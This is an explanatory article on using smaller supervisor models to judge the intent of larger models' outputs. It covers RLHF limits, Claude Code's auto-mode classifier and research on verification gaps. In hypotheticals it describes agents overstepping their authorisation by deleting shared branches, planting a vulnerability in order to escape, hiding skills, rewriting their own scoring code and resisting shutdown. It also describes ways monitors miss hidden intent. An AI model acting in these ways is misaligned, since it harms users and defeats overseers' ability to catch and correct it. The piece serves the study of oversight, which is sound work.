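# Using simpler supervisor models to judge the intent behind a larger model's outputs

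## What a supervisor model does and where the idea comes from

A supervisor model is an AI model that reads another model's output and judges what that output is for. The other model, called the supervised model, is usually larger or more capable. Developers use supervisors because AI systems now produce more work than people can read, and some of that work is too hard for people to check. The supervisor returns a verdict, which can be a label, a score or a reasoned judgement. Engineers also call supervisors judges, monitors or classifiers, depending on the job.

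Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want from them. Aligning a large model directly means shaping everything it might write or do, while a supervisor has the narrower task of recognising what an output is for and whether that purpose is acceptable. The proposal assumes that people can train a small model to do this narrower task well and then use it to keep the large model aligned. It is still disputed whether, and by how much, evaluating an output is easier than producing one.

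### Human feedback and where it fails

Most of the models concerned are large language models, which learn from a huge body of text to predict how a passage continues. Developers then fine-tune them, which means training them further on a smaller, chosen set of examples to change how they behave. One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare responses to the same request and mark the better one. Developers use those marks to train a second model, the reward model, which gives higher scores to responses it predicts people would prefer. The language model then writes many responses, the reward model scores them, and further training makes the language model more likely to produce responses that score well. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's account of its safety plans, explains that developers work this way because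 rating a response is easier, faster and cheaper for a person than writing a good one.

A reward model is already a simple supervisor, since it judges outputs in place of the people whose ratings it learned from. But it can learn only what those people were able to express in their ratings. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper et al., 2023) separates two sources of bad ratings. People make simple mistakes when they are short of time, attention or care, which the paper considers a tractable problem. They also misjudge difficult work even with full information and plenty of time, which the paper considers a fundamental problem.

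Google DeepMind gives the example of a legal contract several thousand pages long. Expert lawyers would need a very long time to establish that it does what the client wanted, and their work would produce only one rating. For comparison, Leike (2022), in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, puts the human feedback used to train InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that followed instructions, at about 50,000 comparisons. Leike (2023), in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, drew a graph in which the difficulty of the tasks AI can do rises as AI improves, while the difficulty of the tasks people can reliably evaluate stays constant. Leike expected human feedback to start failing around the point where the two lines cross.

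Lack of attention does damage well before that point. Claude Code is Anthropic's programming assistant, which writes code and runs commands on a user's computer. For a long time, it asked permission before running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which an outside vendor paid 1,053 people to work through a coding session where one permission request showed a plainly dangerous command. The vendor did not tell the testers what it was measuring. The testers refused the command 143 times (13.6%), while an automated supervisor blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands when they appeared early in a session, and about 5% when they appeared after fifty or more requests.

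Anthropic sells the product, and the testers were not risking their own code, so the human result may make the machine look somewhat better by comparison. The commands were also easy to recognise as dangerous when read. The trial is therefore good evidence about tired reviewers but little evidence about work they cannot understand. Consistent with this, Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of Claude's plans, which suggests that people do look when they are shown something worth reading.

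Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for both the problem of supervising AI systems on work that their supervisors cannot reliably check unaided and the methods for doing so. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) introduced the term with the example of an office-cleaning robot. The robot should maximise how happy its user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours. Nobody has those hours for every training run, so the developer uses a quicker measure, such as whether any dirt is visible, and a robot can do well on that measure by sweeping the mess under the rug.

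By 2022 the concern had shifted from supervisors who lacked time to supervisors less capable than the model. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ask for supervision that stays reliable after models reach roughly human ability. They borrow the example of medical advice, in which a language model has absorbed more medical research than any clinician, but also much debunked research and uninformed chatter, and the people questioning it may lack the medical training to tell these apart. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes the same difficulty as getting a reliable training signal from supervisors who are scarce, limited or less capable than the model.

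A supervisor model addresses the cost of oversight more directly than its difficulty. Google DeepMind treats these as separate problems. People with AI assistance might be able to judge a hard output correctly, but having them check every action of a system in daily use would be too expensive, so a cheaper model has to do it. Google DeepMind acknowledges that this model will be less accurate than the human process it imitates and typically weaker than the model it oversees. It therefore wants the supervisor to detect cases it can't judge reliably and escalate them. One advantage is that a model that only reads and returns verdicts has few ways of doing harm itself, apart from failing to flag what it should.

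### One output, from command to verdict

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes a case in which a user asked Claude Code to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work within a repository, where programmers keep their code. Local branches are stored on one person's machine, while remote branches are stored on a server, where a whole team may depend on them. The agent (a model that acts through tools as well as writing text) listed the remote branches, built a pattern to select names, and issued a command to delete the matches.

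In auto mode, the feature Anthropic built after incidents of this kind, a supervisor checks a command before it runs. Harmless steps such as reading a file skip the check, but a deletion on a shared server does not. The supervisor reads a transcript of the session, which Anthropic cuts down to the user's messages and the agent's actions, and works out what the command would do. It is instructed to judge a command by its effect rather than its wording, so if an agent writes a script and runs it, the supervisor judges the contents of the script.

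The supervisor then compares the action with a standard. Anthropic supplies more than twenty rules on what to block, a short list of exceptions, and guidance on judging what the user has authorised. Under that guidance, anything the agent chose for itself counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. Here the supervisor blocks the deletion because the request was vague, the deletion is irreversible, and the user may have meant only the local branches.

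Anthropic calls this supervisor a classifier, the general word for a model that sorts its inputs into fixed categories, in this case "allow" and "block". It is an ordinary language model, Sonnet 4.6, working from written instructions. It first makes a quick decision to allow or block each command. If it decides to block, it checks the command again using a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that a model writes before it answers or acts.

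The response to a supervisor's verdict depends on how the developers want to use it. In auto mode, the supervisor blocks the command, and the agent receives the reason along with an instruction to look for a safer route. If the supervisor blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the program stops the agent and turns to the user. Google DeepMind describes heavier responses for systems in use, including a detailed audit of the model and shutdown. It would normally send even a very confident alarm to an audit first, because a mistaken shutdown is so disruptive.

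Developers can also use the supervisor's verdicts to train the supervised model. The supervisor then replaces the reward model. It scores the supervised model's many attempts, and training reinforces whatever scored well. Errors are more serious in this role, because a wrong verdict on a live command leads to one bad deletion or one needless interruption, whereas a supervisor that keeps approving bad deletions during training will produce a model that makes more of them.

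### Three meanings of "intent"

Anthropic describes auto mode as catching dangerous actions "that aren't aligned with user intent". Other writers write about the intent of the model or of an output. The branch deletion shows how much these kinds of intent can differ.

The user's intent is what the user wanted and authorised. The four-word instruction leaves this uncertain, but the user most likely wanted to delete their own stale branches. The purpose of the output is what the command is suited to do, which here is to remove branches that other people may be using. A supervisor can establish this purpose from the command and its context without knowing what anyone wanted.

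A model's intent is the goal it was pursuing, so far as one can attribute a goal to it. The command alone does not reveal that goal, because an agent could issue the same delete command for any of the four reasons Anthropic lists for dangerous actions. The agent may be overeager, understanding the task but going further than the user would approve. It may have made an honest mistake, such as taking a shared branch for its own. It may have followed instructions that someone planted in a file or web page it read, an attack known as prompt injection. Or the model may be misaligned and pursuing a goal of its own, though Anthropic reported that it was not seeing this in practice at the time.

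Whether the model made a mistake or had a goal of its own hardly matters to the decision to block. Anthropic stops the action in both cases because the purpose of the command exceeds what the user authorised. The same command would have been fine if the user had asked to delete those remote branches, so the supervisor cannot judge by purpose alone. The model's intent matters more when the developers decide whether to give the agent better information, because it mistook the owner of a branch, or to withhold the next task, because it has its own goal. Intent also matters when every action looks harmless and only the chain of thought reveals the goal. Anthropic expects a monitor that reads the reasoning to catch such cases and its own classifier to miss them.

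### Where the idea comes from

The researcher Paul Christiano is largely responsible for this field's attention to intent. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), he called an AI aligned with its operator, H, when it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". This definition covers an AI's motives but not its competence. An assistant that buys apples because it believes H likes apples is aligned even if H prefers oranges. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he used the more specific name "intent alignment" for the same property.

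Under this definition, an agent that deleted its colleagues' branches in the honest belief that they were its own was trying to do what the user wanted, so a supervisor that checked only for this would let the command through. Christiano also acknowledged that the definition's terms were imprecise. He thought it was unclear what "intention" means for an AI system, and that it could not simply be inferred from the training objective. Evolution similarly selected humans for reproductive fitness, but humans do not try to maximise fitness. Christiano found "what H wants" even more problematic.

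Later that year, in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed training one model to learn from the user's feedback what to achieve, and another to learn how to achieve it. They stated that this depends on two assumptions: that a model can learn a user's intentions accurately enough, given that most people manage to learn one another's, and that for many tasks it is easier to evaluate an outcome than to produce the right behaviour. They noted exceptions to the second assumption, such as questions with a yes-or-no answer, and did not address whose preferences the system should serve.

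Leike later reduced the second assumption to a slogan, "Evaluation is easier than generation", and gave everyday examples, such as that most people can choose between two smartphones but almost nobody can build one. He grants that the reverse is true of signatures and encryption, and that outputs built to deceive may be much harder to evaluate. With a small supervisor, evaluation has to be easier by a wider margin than in Leike's examples, to make up for the supervisor's lesser ability.

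In 2023 several writers on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI alignment, sketched similar arrangements, but none reported an experiment. *Aligned AI as a wrapper around an LLM* (2023) proposes leaving the large model unaligned and having a smaller AI, trained for alignment, control all its interactions with the world. The small model would decide when to consult the large one and would rely on it even for knowledge of human values. The author raises the question of how to train such a wrapper and answers "I don't know." The first commenter objected that if the large model's actions have effects too subtle for people to judge, the wrapper will either miss them too or need to be so capable that aligning it becomes the new problem. This objection applies to every scheme of this type. The commenter still thought the idea might give people more time, and the author replied that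 one step might be enough if it produced a system somewhat better than the best human researchers at working out the next step.

*Towards a solution to the alignment problem via objective detection and evaluation* (Colognese, 2023) focuses on the model's intent. It argues that, in an idealised setting, an overseer avoids catastrophe if it can detect every objective a system has, evaluate where pursuing those objectives would lead, and shut the system down in time. Colognese doubted that an overseer could detect objectives from behaviour alone, because two systems with different objectives can behave identically on any given set of inputs, and a capable deceiver would do so deliberately. The proposal therefore calls for tools that read a model's internal workings. In a more modest version, the overseer permits only objectives it knows how to evaluate and shuts down a system that starts to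 pursue any other.

*A Proposal for AI Alignment* (Arne B, 2023) describes supervisor models with opposed incentives. A "Police" model earns rewards for punishing the main model's misconduct, and a "Defendant" model earns them for rewarding its good behaviour. When the two disagree, a "Judge" decides, and the loser is penalised. The Judge is a trained model at first, but a human takes over once disagreements become rare. The system uses the verdicts to withhold bad outputs and to train the main model. Arne B assumed that recognising a wicked act is easier than carrying one out, and worried that clever Police and Defendant models might learn to manipulate the Judge. Research on debate between AI models develops the adversarial part of this idea, and OpenAI's *Weak to strong generalization* examines whether small models can supervise larger ones at all.

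The version that reached ordinary users is narrower than any of these. Since August 14, 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans have started in auto mode unless the user or an administrator has chosen otherwise. Its supervisor checks whether a single action in a session falls within what the user authorised. It does not run the larger model or list its objectives. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

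## Is judging intent easier to align than generating outputs?

Calling a supervisor "easier to align" than the model it watches can mean three things. The first is that judging takes less capability than producing, so a small model can do it. The second is that good judgement is easier to specify, and to learn from examples, than good work. The third is that a badly aligned judge does less damage because it only returns a verdict. One of these claims can be true while another is false. For example, a small model might be capable enough to judge outputs but learn the wrong standard. It might also be too weak to notice when an output violates a standard it has learned correctly.

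### Whether judging takes less capability

The generation-verification gap is the difference in difficulty between producing a good output and recognising one. Wei's examples in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* include sudoku, which takes a long time to solve but almost none to check, and Instagram, which took engineers years to write although anyone can quickly see whether the site works. Computer scientists formalise the gap by distinguishing P, the class of problems a computer can solve quickly, from NP, the class of problems whose solutions it can check quickly. Most believe the two classes differ, which would mean that some problems are easy to check but hard to solve. CeSIA's *Oversight*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, treats the gap as necessary for scalable oversight to work.

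Language models can sometimes judge outputs that they cannot generate. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes training a small model, Pythia-1B, to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. On networks it had not seen, the model told correct cycles from incorrect ones more than 99% of the time, but when asked to generate cycles, it produced no correct ones.

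Something similar happens with facts. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) invented 150 facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and trained eight open models on sentences stating them. The models could confirm a fact before they could supply it, and when later trained on unrelated material, they lost the ability to supply it first. However, after further training on a changed version of a fact, the models gave only the new answer to an open question but confirmed both the old and new answers when asked to check them. If rules behave like facts here, a supervisor retrained on a revised policy may keep approving what the old policy allowed, unless its training examples include explicit statements that the old rule no longer applies.

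Davidson and colleagues also note that researchers use one name for several gaps. They distinguish the factual gap from a computational one, as in sudoku, and an aesthetic one, as when a reader recognises great prose but cannot write it. Judging intent does not fit neatly into any of these categories. It can require recalling facts, and, like judging prose, it often has no agreed answer to check against, so evidence from puzzles applies to it only loosely.

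The gap also shrinks as the supervised model gets stronger, which is a problem when a weaker model supervises a stronger one. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 15 models checked one another's answers in mathematics, general knowledge and verbal reasoning. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from the weak Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time and its supervisor accepts 95% of the right answers. If the supervisor rejects 68% of the wrong answers, about 82% of the answers it accepts are correct. If it rejects only 17%, about 63% are correct, barely more than the 60% without a supervisor.

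Zhou and colleagues looked for the reason in the answers. Weak models contradict themselves or make surface errors, while strong ones tend to make an early mistake and reason consistently from it, so the whole answer reads well. The checkers often solved the problem themselves and compared results. On hard problems, when a checker rejected a correct answer, its own solution contained a mistake in 39.1% of cases. For a supervisor that checks work by redoing it, judging is no easier than generating. On the hardest problems, and on answers from the strongest models, GPT-4o added little more as a checker than a model with 7 billion parameters. All these models are now well behind the best, so the percentages will have changed, but the supervised model will still be stronger than its supervisor.

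How much a checker helps also depends on which model it checks. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, measured the benefit across 37 models and nine sets of problems as the share of accepted answers that were correct minus the share that would have been correct without a checker. A checker added most when it came from a different model family and least when a model checked its own work. The benefit was larger for mathematical and logical problems than for others. Strong models were also more inclined to accept wrong answers from themselves or closely related models. Claude Code's supervisor is a Claude model watching Claude models, so it may lose some of this benefit, although judging what a user authorised is a different task from marking an answer right or wrong.

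An older result seems to reverse the gap between judging and generating. *The Generative AI Paradox* (West et al., 2023) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 language tasks. Each task had one version that asked for an answer and another that offered a list of answers to choose from. On ten of the tasks, at least one model wrote better answers than people did but chose worse ones. GPT-4 picked the right summary of an article every time when the alternatives were off topic, but 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong. People did about equally well in both cases.

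The study shows that models chose worse than people who write equally well, but not that choosing is harder than writing for models. The study's image models did better at choosing than at generating. Still, the study weakens arguments from everyday life. CeSIA observes that assessing an employee's work is less demanding than doing the job, but this applies to people, who can usually judge more than they can make. A model learns to write by imitating expert text, and nothing guarantees that it also learns to judge such text.

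### When checking is harder than making

The alignment researcher John Wentworth rejects the general principle that checking a solution is easier than producing one. As a counterexample, he points out that writing a program that eventually stops is trivial, but no algorithm can determine for every program whether it will stop. Wentworth suspects that people get the opposite intuition from thinking about NP, which by definition contains only problems with solutions that are easy to check. This reduces the principle to the claim that checking is easier than solving among problems that are easy to check.

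Defenders reply that the example compares unlike tasks, because the writer picks one program while the checker has to deal with every program anyone might submit. If the checker can reject whatever it can't follow, it only has to recognise plain cases, which it can do. It can also require evidence. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but recognising that a number is such a product is very hard unless whoever made the number supplies the two factors. A supervisor can likewise reject any output whose purpose it can't make out. However, it will then also reject sound work that is hard to read, and this may include a strong model's most valuable work.

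Wentworth's deeper worry is about opponents who look for the one flaw a reviewer will miss. He argues that reviewing a scientific paper is easier than writing one only because nobody expects reviewers to catch everything. Against such an opponent, a reviewer has to search everywhere, because a single missed flaw is enough for the opponent to succeed. CeSIA has the same reservation and gives secure software as a case where checking can be harder than writing.

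Ordinary work can be delegated if there is a fair chance of detecting cheating, even if detection isn't certain. A flaw is also much easier to confirm than to find. Leike notes that a person who would never have spotted a bug can usually tell whether it is real once another model has pointed it out. Methods such as debate build on this. But confirming reported bugs never establishes that none are left. Judging intent has the same problem, because a supervisor can quote a line to support the claim that an output serves a purpose nobody authorised, but has nothing to quote to support the claim that it serves no such purpose.

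*Stopping unaligned LLMs is easy!*, a forum post, suggests passing everything a powerful system writes to a simpler language model, perhaps one no better than GPT-3, which stops the system at the first sign of a bad plan. The post assumes that the system is not superintelligent in any single step and that the steps share only plain text, so any plan must pass through text the simpler model sees. A commenter imagined asking a superintelligent model for a drug and getting back a short formula, and asked how an older model could tell whether the drug had deadly side effects that appear years later. The author answered that such a formula would break the assumption about single steps, and the commenter replied that this was the point of the example.

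The commenter has the stronger argument, at least about the output. The formula answers the request and contains no suspicious wording, so a supervisor that doesn't know the relevant pharmacology can't tell what it is for. Another commenter challenged the remaining assumptions, arguing that developers already give models memory and retrieval, and that a model can leave information for itself in its environment. The post's argument might still hold for a system that has to plan at length in readable text before it arrives at the formula.

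### Whether good judgement is easier to learn

A supervisor with enough ability still has to learn the right standard. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) makes the most careful argument that standards are easier to learn than behaviour, starting from a puzzle about training on human preferences.

Suppose developers have pairs of responses, each with a better and a worse response to the same request. They can adjust the language model directly until it gives the better responses more probability. Or they can use the pairs to train a reward model, as described earlier, and train the language model on the reward model's scores for its fresh responses. The second method usually gives better results, though in theory it shouldn't, because the reward model contains no information beyond the pairs and the fresh responses add no new human opinion.

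Both routes assume that the probability of a person preferring response A to response B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is a score and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A reward model learns r separately, while direct training uses the language model's log-probability for the whole response as r. Swamy and colleagues prove that both routes produce the same language model if both kinds of model can express exactly the same scores and training always finds the best solution.

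Their explanation for why practice differs runs as follows.

1. For many tasks, the rule that scores a response is simpler than the procedure that writes the best one.
2. Neural networks tend to find simple rules from fewer examples, even when they are large enough to express complicated ones.
3. So a reward model trained on the pairs settles on a fairly simple rule that is roughly right.
4. Reinforcement learning then has to consider only those policies that are best under some simple rule. (A policy is a model regarded as a way of choosing what to write next.) Direct training has to search among all policies, with the same data.

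A further theorem shows that direct training would reach the same result as learning a rule and then optimising for it, if direct training could be confined to the smaller set of policies and reinforcement learning found the exact optimum for the learned rule. The argument therefore depends on a task where judging is simpler than generating, a training process that favours simple rules, and near-perfect optimisation. It also assumes that a single score can describe what people prefer, which Swamy and colleagues concede is unreasonable when the data pool many raters.

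They tested the explanation by training Pythia models to write summaries, using the same starting model, preference pairs and optimisation method on both routes. GPT-4o still preferred the summaries from the indirect route, through a scorer. Nearly tripling the amount of model-written training data barely improved that result, which is evidence against the idea that the advantage comes from the extra samples. They then tried to remove the advantage by changing the task. With two-word summaries, writing is about as simple as scoring, and the indirect route's lead fell to roughly one percentage point. In another test, they scored each summary by its overlap with a human-written reference summary. An accurate scorer for that task has to contain the reference text, and anything that contains the text can also reproduce it, so scoring is no simpler than writing. The lead disappeared in that test.

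A minor result is the most telling one for supervisor models. When reward models picked the best of several summaries, one much smaller than the model that wrote them did about as well as one of equal size, and a larger one brought no visible improvement. This is direct evidence that a small model can usefully judge a larger model's work, though only for summaries and with models that are small by today's standards.

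Razin and colleagues dispute one piece of the evidence that judging is easier to learn than generating. Swamy's team had found that a language model scoring responses by its own log-probabilities judges pairs less accurately than a separate reward model, and attributed the gap to generating being harder to learn. Razin's team prove that a model can learn to score correctly this way without becoming any good at generating, as it did with the Hamiltonian cycles. They attribute the lower accuracy to the model's reliance on wording instead. They trained both kinds of scorer to prefer sentences of agreement to sentences of disagreement, then tested them on paraphrases. The separate reward models stayed at 100% accuracy, while the log-probability scorers fell from 100% to about 2%, preferring the wrong sentence nearly every time. The small-scorer result and the two tests that removed the lead still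 stand, because they do not depend on the disputed point. But a supervisor can evidently judge all its training examples correctly by relying on their wording, then fail when they are rephrased.

This carries over to intent only in part. Some of the standard is simple. "Don't delete what other people rely on unless the user asked for it" is far shorter than a description of how to program, and even Anthropic's twenty-odd rules are short by that measure. Applying the standard is less simple, because the verdict depends on particulars such as who owns a branch and what this user meant. The reference-summary test was similar, in that no general rule could replace knowledge of the individual case. The supervisor can get by with the simple rule if the transcript supplies the particulars, but more training data of the same kind won't make up for missing ones.

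### Judging intent instead of correctness

Judging a model's intent can be much easier than judging whether its output is correct. To recognize that an agent is about to delete branches on a shared server, a supervisor must be able to read the command, but it doesn't need to be able to write the software on those branches. Sometimes the model's reasoning also includes an explicit statement of its goal, which a supervisor needs no expertise to understand. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) reports that when models exploit flaws in their training rewards or fall for planted instructions, their reasoning often includes explicit statements that they are doing so.

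How well a judge performs can also depend heavily on the question it is asked. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) studied explanations that models gave to people whose requests had been denied. Three AI judges rated each explanation on whether its reasons were true and on whether acting on it would get the request allowed, and an exact check determined whether it would. When asked about truth, the judges gave 84% to 89% of explanations one of the top two marks, and these ratings hardly separated advice that would work from advice that would not. When asked about the outcome, GPT-6 Luna ranked working advice above failing advice 97% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Asking about the outcome is close to asking about the output's purpose, so the result favours asking supervisors about purpose explicitly. It did not hold for every judge, as Qwen3.8-27B scored only 67% on the same question.

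*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) describes when a reader can detect intent in a model's reasoning. The harmful action must require reasoning, the written text must contain that reasoning, and the reader must be able to follow it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* warns that models may not keep thinking aloud, for instance if developers reward shorter reasoning or if models become aware that someone is reading.

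Evidence of a model's intent often appears in text that the supervisor doesn't see. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) gave open-weight reasoning models misleading hints and compared their reasoning with their final answers. In 55.4% of the cases where the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence, the answer did not mention it, so a supervisor that saw only final answers would have missed it. This figure was above 90% for two of the models. In 11.8% of cases, neither the reasoning nor the answer acknowledged the hint, so a supervisor could not have caught it by reading either one. The study tested how hints influenced answers to questions, not whether models were plotting.

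An agent's written reasoning can also help distinguish a misguided goal from a slip. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) contrasts an agent that misread an ambiguous instruction and deliberately changed a computer's global security settings with one that clicks "delete" when it means to save a file. The study uses the agents' written thoughts, which it describes as an imperfect proxy, to separate such cases. It is harder to establish whether one can attribute a goal to a model at all.

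Judging intent instead of correctness helps most with actions that have a plain effect and with models that reason openly. It doesn't help with the drug formula, because the supervisor needs the missing expertise just to see what the output is for. The user's intent may also be missing from the record. Even a skilled supervisor can't infer from "clean up old branches" a distinction that the user never expressed, though a sensible one can stop and ask.

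### Whether a judge's mistakes do less harm

A supervisor that can only return verdicts cannot itself delete files or send money, and Google DeepMind sees this as the advantage of the arrangement. Adding even a poor supervisor is fairly safe if everything else stays the same. One that misses nine in ten bad outputs still stops the rest, though its false alarms take up time.

People usually act differently once they have seen a supervisor's verdict. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* cites experiments in which people confirmed or changed a system's assessment after seeing it. They usually went along with the system even when it was wrong, and more so under time pressure. A supervisor's approval can therefore remove a human check that would otherwise have caught the problem. The same page warns that if developers feed these rubber-stamped verdicts back to the judge as corrections,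 they contaminate the data meant to improve it.

A single supervisor model also brings the same blind spots to every output it reads, whereas a group of human reviewers miss different things. The damage is greater when the supervisor's verdicts also train the supervised model. The claim that a supervisor's mistakes do less harm is therefore strongest when the supervisor blocks individual actions in addition to existing checks, and weak when it replaces those checks or provides the reward.

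### The regress objection

A reader of Arne B's scheme of Police, Defendant and Judge models asked why developers who know how to align the judge wouldn't align the main model the same way and do without a judge. The reader added that if the judge needs its own judge, the series never ends. *Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research* calls this a chicken-and-egg problem. The argument for each system's safety is that a safe assistant helped oversee it, but nobody has yet built the first safe assistant.

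One reply is that judging intent and generating outputs are different jobs, even if the training method is the same. Swamy and colleagues argue that a limited number of human judgements may be enough to teach a model a standard but not enough to teach it how to behave. On their account, the advantage of learning the standard first should disappear with unlimited data, and the objection would then be right. Their experiments showed no sign of this, since the advantage stayed at 10 to 12 percentage points as they varied the amount of data.

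Arne B answered instead that the chain stops at human judgement, because the final judge is a person and the models only reduce how often anyone has to consult that person. This works only for outputs that people can judge when they take the time, and many people want scalable oversight for work that is beyond them. *Quick thoughts* accepts that limit and argues for building systems only for tasks that unaided people feel competent to judge, and for releasing a system only if both unaided and AI-assisted reviewers find it safe. Critics in the discussion replied that developers will keep building more capable models whatever tasks they are meant for, and that somebody will have to oversee those models too.

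A supervisor may also be useful when it is no better aligned than the model it watches, as long as the two make different mistakes. Lu and colleagues found an advantage for checkers from another model family, which suggests that models from different families do make different mistakes in problem-solving. The same may not be true of judging intent, because two models from different companies may have learned from similar human ratings. If those raters were fooled by a certain kind of polished but harmful answer, both models may have learned to favor it.

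Together, the replies show that the objection does not prove supervisors are pointless in general. The objection still applies to a supervisor trained on the same feedback as the main model, for tasks where that feedback was already unreliable.

### A test to run before building

None of these arguments settles whether a given small model can judge a given kind of work, and published results vary too much to be a guide. A small trial will be more informative. It would compare the candidate supervisor's judgments with those of experts on the same sample of outputs from the actual task.

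*Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025) tested its judges on 80 human-marked proofs before relying on them. These were enough to show that a general-purpose model, asked to assess each proof as a whole, agreed poorly with the human marks. The paper then split the job among five narrower judges, one for the final answer and four for particular kinds of faulty step. These reached an overall F1 score of 0.93, where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. The judge for final answers was GPT-4o-mini, a small model even then.

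Results were worse in law. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) gave models the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts, and had another model grade the written answers. Its grades differed substantially from those of the human assessors. The answers' fluent, professional prose hid serious reasoning errors, and a model supervising legal work would encounter the same kind of prose.

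In such a trial, the outputs should come from the model that the supervisor will watch, because Zhou and colleagues show that using a weaker model can make the supervisor look better than it is. Some outputs should be unacceptable in subtle ways, or the trial will be as easy as the one in which GPT-4 scored perfectly against off-topic summaries. The experts should judge the outputs before seeing the supervisor's judgements, for the reason that *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* gives. At least two experts should judge each output independently, since a supervisor can hardly be expected to match people who disagree with each other. The developers should separately count the unacceptable outputs that the supervisor passes and the acceptable ones it flags, because a judge that approves nearly everything will score well on any sample that is mostly acceptable.

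Giving the experts only what the supervisor will see is useful for at least part of the sample. If they can't tell from the transcript what the user wanted or what the output would do, a better model won't solve the problem, so the developers need to change what the supervisor reads. If the experts can tell but the candidate can't, a stronger candidate or a narrower question may help, as it did with the proofs. If even experts with full information and plenty of time can't agree on an output's purpose, the supervisor has no standard to learn yet.

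## Defining intent and labelling examples of it

Training or testing a supervisor on intent requires labelled examples, and two annotators working separately should usually agree on the label. One workable definition is that a model is intentionally misaligned when it attempts an action it knows violates its specification, the document in which its developers set out how it should behave. An annotator can find the attempt in the transcript and check it against the specification. It is harder to establish whether the model knew about the violation, because the transcript contains only what the model wrote and did.

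### The same code, two labels

Suppose an agent is writing code for an AI company's internal software. It needs to query a database, and it finds a library function that accepts queries as text. Unless something cleans that text first, an attacker can insert commands. The documentation is unclear about whether the function cleans the text, and in fact it doesn't. The agent calls the function without cleaning the text itself, and the company deploys the vulnerable code.

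If the agent wrote in its reasoning that the missing check was a great opportunity to escape, almost any annotator will call the flaw deliberate. Without that line, the same code, causing the same damage, could easily be a programming mistake.

A model that fails a test of some dangerous skill may lack the skill or may be hiding it. The intent label therefore depends on how the transcript relates to the agent that produced it.

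This makes it hard to create difficult examples. Deleting the incriminating line would make the code example harder for a supervisor, but that line was also the annotator's only reason for calling the flaw deliberate. Developers have the same problem when they write artificial misconduct to estimate how much a supervisor misses. The definition becomes less reliable as the evidence weakens, but it still works for the many clear cases, such as an agent that rewrites the program that scores its work and admits, when asked, that it knew this broke the rules.

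### Intention as the reason for acting

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention by an agent's reasons for acting, without mentioning rules. An agent intends the outcomes it chose its action to bring about. An outcome was a reason for acting if a different action would have been just as good for the agent had the outcome been certain to happen anyway. For example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them.

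One of their examples is Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and knows that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Suppose the payout is worth 100 to Bob, the garage is worth 20, and he doesn't care about the car. Burning the garage is then worth 80 to him, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the insurer were going to pay regardless, doing nothing would be worth 100 and he would not burn the garage, so he intended to collect the money. If the car were going to burn regardless, doing nothing would still be worth 0 and he would still burn the garage, so he did not intend to destroy the car.

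In symbols, let π be the policy the agent follows, π′ another policy it could have followed, and U its utility, meaning how good the result is for the agent. The agent intends a set of outcomes Y if

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π′, with Y held at the values it takes under π]

and no smaller set of outcomes would satisfy the inequality. (E stands for the expected value.) The condition about smaller sets keeps out side effects. Holding both the payout and the burnt car fixed would also satisfy the inequality, but the payout is enough by itself. Sometimes the smallest set contains several outcomes, as when Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good and to save tax, and no one of these would have persuaded her.

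The definition also covers the steps towards a goal. If a robot has to resist being switched off in order to fetch coffee, it intends to resist. Outcomes that the agent doesn't believe it can affect never count as intended.

Ward's definition and the definition based on knowledge give different answers for the branch deletion described earlier. Suppose the agent knew that colleagues were using some of the branches and deleted them anyway to tidy the list. On Ward's definition, the colleagues' lost work is an unintended side effect, because the agent was only trying to tidy the list. But the agent knew that it was breaking a rule, so the deletion is deliberate on the definition based on knowledge. Lawyers recognise both ideas: direct intent requires that the person wanted the result, while indirect intent extends to side effects that were almost certain. A supervisor that looked only for direct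 intent would excuse a good deal of damage that the model knowingly caused, so annotators should record what the model knew separately from what it was trying to achieve.

Ward and colleagues turn their definition into an experiment, in which the investigator fixes an outcome, runs the agent again and looks for a change in behaviour. They apply it to CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs through a level to collect a coin. Other researchers had trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right, then placed the coin directly in front of it. The agent ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level, so getting the coin could not have been its only reason for going there. Agents trained with coins in varied places changed course.

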